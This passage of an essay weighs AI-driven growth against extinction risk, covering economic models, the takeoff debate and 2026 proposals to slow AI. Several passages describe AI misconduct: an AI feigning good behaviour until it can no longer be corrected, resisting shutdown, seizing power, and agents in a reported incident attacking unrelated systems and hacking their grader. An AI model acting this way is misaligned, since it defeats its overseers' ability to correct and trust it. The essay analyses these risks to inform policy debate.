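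Jones weighs the benefit of faster growth against the risk of extinction using what people pay to avoid dying. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or roughly six times a year's consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, so running it is worthwhile. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, and it is best never to start running AI.

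Even at 1%, society should stop eventually, because the value people put on a year of life rises faster than their income. The time to stop is when

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual extinction risk.

Here that means stopping when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which Jones measures by γ (the θ in the earlier formula for interest rates). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, while if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

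| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. That is 6 now and can never exceed 7, so even infinite income would raise the value of life by only a sixth. With γ at 1, the value has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite income. Jones finds that unappealing, and economists mostly use values of γ above 1.

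The risk people should accept also depends on their income. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept even the 2% annual risk, while someone who consumes twice the average should refuse even the 1% risk.

### Why longer lives matter more than higher incomes

In Jones's second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society first uses the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate may also halve, which raises life expectancy to 200. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

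| What AI brings if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and doubled life expectancy | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite income and doubled life expectancy | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With γ at 2, raising growth from 10% to the point of infinite income increases the acceptable risk by about two percentage points. Doubling life expectancy increases it by 24 points. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so the two are "in the same units", as Jones puts it. Extra income has diminishing returns, but in this model an extra year of life doesn't. If future years counted as much as present ones, a 50% chance of living 200 years would be worth as much as a certainty of living 100. The cutoffs in the table are lower because people in the model discount the future.

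Growth optimists need to show whether AI would cure the diseases of old age, and whether a less dangerous kind of AI could do the same. The answers affect how much danger is worth accepting far more than the growth rate does. Whether output grows by 10% or 30% a year makes little difference.

Jones leaves out safety research and notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be reduced any further. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause, which is best for some values, according to a 2025 correction. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would think the chance of extinction much worse and would accept less risk.

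### The deaths that delay would cause

Andreessen does not calculate how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. He calls deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but was slowed down. Most people see a difference between killing someone and slowing down research that might have saved them. Anyone who rejects that difference also has to count the people AI might kill.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million deaths. The world has about 8 billion people, so a rise of one percentage point in the chance of extinction adds 80 million expected deaths. So even on Andreessen's terms, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

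The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more careful version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he considers AI far more capable than people and counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares building such AI to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

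Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The limit also falls if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, it is about 44%.

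These limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk, given that some people will die before the launch. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of catastrophe falls each year by more than about 2.5 percentage points multiplied by the chance of a successful launch.

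The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of eight months if the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If it removes only a hundredth, waiting reduces the risk so little that it is best to launch at once, even if the risk starts at 50%.

But the assumed death rate makes these delays too short. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day means a little under 0.8% of people die each year, less than a third of the rate in the model. Most people alive today will die decades from now, and the model's constant 2.5% rate makes many of those deaths happen too early. With a death rate of 0.8%, the eight-month delay becomes about eleven years, or somewhat less because today's population is ageing.

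Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before using it widely, because researchers can learn the most about safety once they have the actual system to study. In one example, AGI is five years away by default and the risk starts at 20%. The best choice would be to skip those five years, if people could, and then pause for 1.3 years. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including work moving to less careful countries or the pause becoming permanent.

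The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counts Bostrom's paper as accelerationist and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper does favor reaching AGI quickly, but Andreessen would object to its pause. Bostrom warns that anyone choosing a date must weigh factors the paper leaves out, including the effect on future generations.

### People who haven't been born

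Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. With no other dangers, humanity would last at least another 870,000 years on average. Delaying AI by a year deprives future generations of at most about one year of its benefits. On this view, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by about one in 870,000, or roughly 0.0001 percentage points. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

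Not everyone accepts that future people count in this way. On a strict person-affecting view, not being born harms nobody. The argument also needs humanity to have a long future once it gets past AI. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, forever, humanity survives four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk adds only one more. The benefit of removing it is enormous only if the present is an unusually dangerous period, which philosophers call a time of perils. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that it is.

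When Jones makes people in his model care more about the distant future, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%, with γ at 2 and infinite income, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk jumps to 91%. The model keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, which is impossible in a finite world. If the number of births each year is constant instead, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%.

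Even that figure assumes that the alternative is never to use AI. If people could wait a few decades and then have the same medicine with much less risk, future generations would lose almost nothing, but people who are old or ill today would lose a great deal. Better estimates of the risk would not resolve this conflict between their interests.

### When faster growth lowers the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the argument about future generations to defend faster growth, even though it seems to favour going slowly. They study existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. They point out that stagnation is dangerous too, because nuclear weapons and engineered diseases won't go away if research stops, and if some risk remains every year forever, catastrophe is eventually certain.

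In the simplest model, the annual extinction risk depends on the level of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage of technology, with a 0.1% risk each year, before reaching safer technology. If this stage lasts a century, the total risk is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the total risk is about 4.9%.

Wealth also makes people willing to give up more of their income for safety, because they have less use for extra consumption and more to lose by dying. Risk may therefore rise as technology advances and then fall as people spend more on protection. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have also used it to describe pollution. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because otherwise spending on safety never reduces the risk fast enough.

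Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with growth of 2% a year, γ at 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1% a year that starts to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so if the jump itself carried a 2% risk of extinction, it would make survival less likely. But an AI that ended every other risk at once would be worth launching even if it had a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, provided that waiting couldn't make it safer.

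The argument assumes, among other things, that safer technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. If AI made it much quicker to design a virus but no quicker to build a vaccine factory, faster progress could raise the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up everything else makes eventual catastrophe certain.

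The benefit from wealth also depends on governments spending sensibly on safety. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. This objection is serious for AI, since competition between companies and countries is one of the main reasons they are developing it so fast. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the model assumes people are still in charge. A government can't use its wealth to buy safety from an AI that has already taken control.

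The most important condition is that the danger builds up over time, as it does for a country that is at risk every year it keeps nuclear weapons. But some of the danger from AI arises each time someone builds a more powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict, and moving faster doesn't remove any of those steps. If two steps each carry a 5% risk, the total is just under 10% whether they take two years or twenty.

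Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this kind of risk with a number ζ. Advancing technology m times as fast multiplies the annual risk by m^ζ and divides the time needed by m, so it multiplies total risk over the same stretch of progress by m^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, as in Jones's first model. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, perhaps because researchers have less time to learn from one system before building the next. When ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk.

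With the best possible safety policy, faster progress can lower the risk even when ζ is well above 1. In the paper's illustration, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 5 when people are already spending on safety. But this assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, as testing sewage for new diseases does. That assumption is less plausible for AI if each new system needs its own long study.

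A newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually positive and may easily be high. That rate could still be lower than the current one, especially for a single technology like AI. The result therefore doesn't support the business site 2PM's claim, in *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), that slowing progress usually makes civilisational failure more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their 2024 paper is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is a large part of what makes their richer future safe. They add that their model doesn't support Andreessen's opposition to heavy AI regulation.

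### What the best delay depends on

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, asks when to launch AGI if the only goal is for humanity to survive. Waiting makes AGI safer but leaves people exposed to other risks. The best time to launch is when another year's delay would add no more to the chance of a safe launch than those other risks would take away.

The table compares this goal with Bostrom's. The chance that AI kills everyone starts at 20%, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The last row assumes a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes, which a successful launch would end.

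| What counts | Research removes 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people alive today, if 2.5% die each year | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| Years of life for people alive today, if 0.8% die each year | Launch at once | 11 years | 4.3 years |
| Humanity's survival | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |

If research removed none of the risk, waiting would be pointless in every row. The best delay also depends on the size of the starting risk. If it were 5% and research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, launching at once would be best for people alive today, but the best delay for humanity's survival would still be about 16 years. People disagree widely about the starting risk, and some put it far above 20%.

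The gap between the rows also means that the people who decide when to launch may not choose what is best for everyone else. Binder worries that selfish actors who value their own survival have reason to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole does. Better safety techniques could then lead them to launch sooner, cancelling some of the benefit.

Choosing between the columns is even harder, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model from one forecasting group's judgements. In that model, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the danger from a given AI system every 2.9 months, cutting it about 18-fold in a year. If the research were half as productive, a year of it would cut the danger only about fourfold.

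Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use from the danger of building a stronger one. If a company slows development without doing more safety research, it prolongs the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, which raises the total risk.

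## What accelerationists and those who expect catastrophe disagree about

People who want to speed AI up and people who want to stop it often expect the same steep growth to continue, but they disagree about what will happen to people as a result. Those who focus on catastrophe think advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity, and that policy should start from that danger.

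### A boom and extinction on one graph

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a graph in 2025 that includes both extreme growth and catastrophe. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr plot American GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and extend it to 2050 in four ways. One line continues the past trend of about 1.9% growth a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, which would make people about 3% richer in 2050 than the trend would. The third rises steeply, and the fourth drops to zero. Wynne and Derr consider the modest boost more reasonable than either of these last two.

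Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, says those lines are labelled "Singularity: Benign" and "Singularity: Extinction", and complains that neither comes from a model or even a spreadsheet. That is true, but Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical and see little empirical evidence for either. They use "singularity" in the looser sense. O'Neill and colleagues have since drawn a similar graph for the whole world, with five lines based on five published studies, and one of the lines also ends in extinction.

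GDP per person would be undefined after extinction, because there would be no people to divide by. Total output might not fall, and could even grow rapidly, if machines went on mining and building after everyone had died. Most growth optimists would call that the worst possible outcome, but Jezos, who doesn't mind if intelligence stops being biological, would have to decide whether it was a success.

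The lines are identical until 2024. The long period of steady growth before then is some evidence that ordinary growth will continue, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the boom or extinction is more likely.

### Extinction without a boom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, doesn't expect an economic boom before a catastrophe. In a 2021 debate he described growth staying at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

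He was arguing with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who expected to see some warning in the economy. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Christiano reasoned that somebody would build a slightly weaker AI before an overwhelmingly powerful one, and that the weaker one would be so profitable that companies would already be using it everywhere. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

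Yudkowsky replied that a slightly weaker design can have a vastly smaller effect. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but they have no industry. Feedback loops also have thresholds. If every 1,000 neutrons in a nuclear reactor produce 999 in the next generation, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size over 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold.

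Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from raising output much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if testing it still takes months. Economists use such bottlenecks to predict slow growth, while Yudkowsky uses them to explain why there might be no economic warning before a catastrophe, since an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't have to wait for approval.

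The reactor comparison makes a sudden takeoff look more certain than it is. A generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second, whereas a new AI model takes weeks or months to train, and METR measured Anthropic's speed-up while it was happening. Christiano also pointed out that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, while companies try to make every AI model as useful as they can. But the chimpanzee example shows that a modest change in design can bring a very wide range of new abilities.

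Ordinary growth in 2026 can't settle the matter, because Yudkowsky and the economists who expect little from AI both predicted it. If world output doubled in four years and everyone was still alive, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast. Until something like that happens, the forecast has to be judged on other evidence, such as how AI systems behave.

GDP could be a poor gauge of AI timelines even if nobody dies suddenly. People who worry about losing control of AI care most about the point of no return, after which humanity can do little to change the outcome. Growth and loss of control would both result from better AI, but they might depend on different abilities or take different amounts of time. An AI that excels at hacking, persuasion and military planning might seize power, or help somebody else seize it, long before AI made hospitals and building sites more productive.

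European conquest is a loose precedent, since many of the conquered peoples lost control of their future well before industrial growth began. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output was growing by only about 0.3% a year in Roodman's series. This doesn't show that loss of control would come first with AI, and Christiano still expected growth to accelerate beforehand because AI products could spread unusually fast. But it does mean that if people wait for 10% growth before taking precautions, they could act too late.

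### Whether AI will have aims of its own

People who expect catastrophe argue that an AI could cause one without being malicious. Developers train AI systems to get results, and they can observe what a system does much more easily than what it is aiming for. Almost any long-term aim is easier for an AI to achieve if it has more money and computers and isn't switched off. An AI with slightly wrong aims would therefore have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it, and to stop behaving well once they couldn't.

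Andreessen has replied that AI is not alive. He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, while a computer program has no such drive and does what people built it to do. This is a good objection to the idea, seen in films, that robots will resent their makers. It is weaker against the argument that an AI would protect itself in order to achieve its goal. A chess program has no desires in the human sense, but it still protects its king because losing the king loses the game.

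In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed individual agents for the group and tried to hack the program grading its work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

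The incident disproves the idea that AI systems only do what people ask. It is weaker evidence that they have lasting aims of their own, because tampering with the grader looks more like cheating for a good mark than a plan to take over the world. But a more capable system might do far more damage pursuing an equally petty goal.

Amodei thinks some pessimists have overstated their case. In an earlier essay, he wrote that their theory contains a hidden assumption that AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. In *on the adolescence of technology*, a forum thread about that essay, one reader answers that people have argued carefully for this conclusion rather than assuming it, and another that even complicated aims can produce ruthless behaviour. Both sides would learn more from reliable ways of identifying a model's aims than from continuing this argument.

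Even some opponents of regulation worry about AI's aims. David Sacks is the former White House AI czar and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". But Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan and admiring account, quotes him as saying that his biggest worry is a company training a superintelligence to regard itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He calls that a recipe for Frankenstein. He disagrees with the pessimists mostly about whether such aims would arise by accident or because a company put them there.

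### Whether markets correct errors in time

Accelerationists trust competition to make AI safer because customers don't want products that attack strangers. Sacks argued in September, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. AI companies also face enormous lawsuits if their products enable a serious cyberattack, so trading some power for reliability is good business. Part of this idea will soon be tested in Europe, where strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Under strict liability, injured people don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

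Liability should work reasonably well for harms that a company can pay for. It works less well for damage that exceeds the company's value, and it can't work for human extinction, which would leave no one to sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. Liability therefore makes it account for only a hundredth of the expected damage.

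Competition can also put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company feels able to slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would prefer all of them slowing down to all of them racing, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

Sacks rejected this excuse. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so if their unreleased models frighten them, they can slow down without anybody's permission. Townhall agrees with him but also calls AI one of the most competitive industries in America, which weakens his argument. Two dominant companies might be able to slow down by themselves, but in a highly competitive industry others would quickly overtake them. The duopoly also looked less secure by late November, when Google had released four Gemini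 4 models in about six weeks and said that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents.

Sacks was still partly right. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Companies can evidently slow down on their own for weeks, though nobody has shown that they can do it for a year.

Amodei also supports some competition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes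 others to do the same. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as he thinks, the benefits of the safety race don't make up for the harm of the race to superintelligence.

### Whether mistakes can be undone

People have mostly made technology safe by using it. Investigators learned from aircraft crashes, and nobody could have written today's aviation rules before the first flights. Amodei makes a related point about the proposal to pause AI in 2023. He argues that the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

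People can learn from a crash only if someone survives it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* divides the problem into stages. At each one, developers need enough time to make sure that the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity, and they can't try again if they fail. AI systems can speed up the safety research, but they also need time to do it.

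Accelerationists answer that delay also does permanent harm, because people die waiting for cures. But a temporary delay at least leaves humanity able to change its mind, which a permanent ban might not.

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In September he wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but that the only safe choice was to stop. The comparison holds only if stopping is possible and waiting would help. Waiting would not help if researchers could learn about dangerous AI only by building it. But Amodei now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so by his own account researchers would have plenty to study during a stop. He rejects a stop because he thinks that authoritarian countries would build AI first, that its benefits are too large to give up, and that careful companies can build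 it safely.

### Who has to prove what

Accelerationists usually want those who would restrict a technology to prove that it is dangerous. Sacks said in 2025 that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry, but that nobody had evidence to justify so much alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes a more careful version of this argument. It treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control, much like earlier general-purpose technologies, and argues that if this view is right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. Restricting AI to a few trusted companies, for instance, would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to build defences.

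Those who expect catastrophe think the people creating the danger should have to show that it is acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of computer scientists in which about two-thirds thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 38% put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. These figures are guesses, but no regulator would approve a drug if that many pharmacologists said the same about it.

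Requiring developers to prove fully that a superintelligent AI would be safe amounts to a ban, because nobody can yet do so. If critics must instead prove fully that it would be dangerous, developers in effect face no limits, because the only conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. A workable rule would have to say how much evidence of safety developers need at each level of capability, and who checks it.

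Sacks puts more responsibility on developers than his reputation suggests. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He objects to letting a government agency decide beforehand whether developers can control it.

### Positions outside the two camps

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in 2023. He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology and their distrust of central control, but thinks superintelligent AI could end humanity. He would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims online. In their case for faster growth, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that protective technology speeds up along with dangerous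 technology. Buterin would make that a deliberate aim.

It isn't always obvious which technologies favour defence, since an AI that finds holes in software helps both the people fixing them and the people exploiting them. Buterin also doubted that defence would always be enough. In 2025 he suggested, as a last resort, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, which few accelerationists would consider part of their programme.

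Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think both camps exaggerate what AI can do by itself. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which will be slower. They place AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years in the same quadrant as many of the industry's fiercest critics, because both groups assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

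Unlike people who welcome the obstacles, Kapoor and colleagues want to remove the useless ones. If AI designs drugs faster than doctors can test them, they would ask whether simulations could safely replace part of the testing. They also want society to become more resilient to attacks and accidents that developers fail to prevent.

They cite their own tests, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that AI agents had produced in open-ended research. METR found its twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks, so both results can be right. If AI remains much worse at open-ended work, institutions will have time to adapt. Yudkowsky would reply that an AI clever enough to kill everyone wouldn't have to go through institutions, and resilience is little help if nobody survives the attack.

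Amodei wants progress at the frontier to slow, though he still expects AI to raise growth greatly and to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its successors persuaded him that safety work needs time to catch up. He expects progress to seem fast even after a slowdown, and doesn't think humanity would lose most of the benefits.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

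By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter urging the US government to back an international system that could slow AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax". The main proposals differ in what they would restrict and who would decide.

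| Proposal | What would slow or stop AI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | An international system for slowing development | Governments |
| Sacks, September | Companies' own caution, with pressure from customers and lawsuits | Companies, and courts after any harm |
| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, September | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Congress |
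| Amodei, November | Waiting periods, and safety requirements at set levels of capability | A qualified agency |
| Altman and Greg Brockman, November | Limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could rise over time | Shared standards |

Amodei's proposed law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that safety work would be exempt, that an agency could extend the wait, and that regulators could block training runs or releases they judged too dangerous. The law would apply only to frontier companies.

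In Ord's terms, the wait sets a minimum time for each trip round the feedback loop, which rules out a mathematical singularity through that loop. Progress could still be very fast. With a 60-day wait, there could be six generations of models in a year. If each doubled the speed of research, research would be 64 times as fast by the end of the year. A 90-day wait would allow four generations, or a 16-fold gain.

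Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations would take AI to a critical level. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under the law Amodei wants. The real delay would be even shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

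Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's. They argue that people could lose control of even an AI with the right aims if it became too much smarter than them. Most accelerationists would not go that far, although Altman wrote that he loves "technological acceleration" but loves people more, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

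They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Everyone can calculate perplexity, but training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would also use other tests, and the limits would probably have to depend mostly on those.

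Sacks says China will race ahead if American companies pause. In The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips and better protection against theft. His plan depends on the export controls almost as much as on the 90-day waiting period. He puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and a few such waits could use up most of it unless the controls also slowed Chinese companies.

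Sacks suspects a different motive behind the push for federal oversight. He has described it as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In August he compared the proposed regulator to the DMV, the American driver licensing office known for long queues. In September he said that METR, which Amodei wants inside AI companies, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent.

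Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), thinks the leading companies would write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. This is plausible, since established companies have often welcomed rules that their rivals couldn't afford to follow. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes for pages about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who would have the power to shut it off.

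But some details are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI companies want regulation for profit. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, leave AI companies open to lawsuits and let regulators stop Anthropic's own training runs. Trump objected that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. Regulatory capture is still possible through the thresholds, which Amodei hasn't specified. If Anthropic and OpenAI helped set them at levels their own models had already passed, the rules would mainly hold back competitors trying to catch up.
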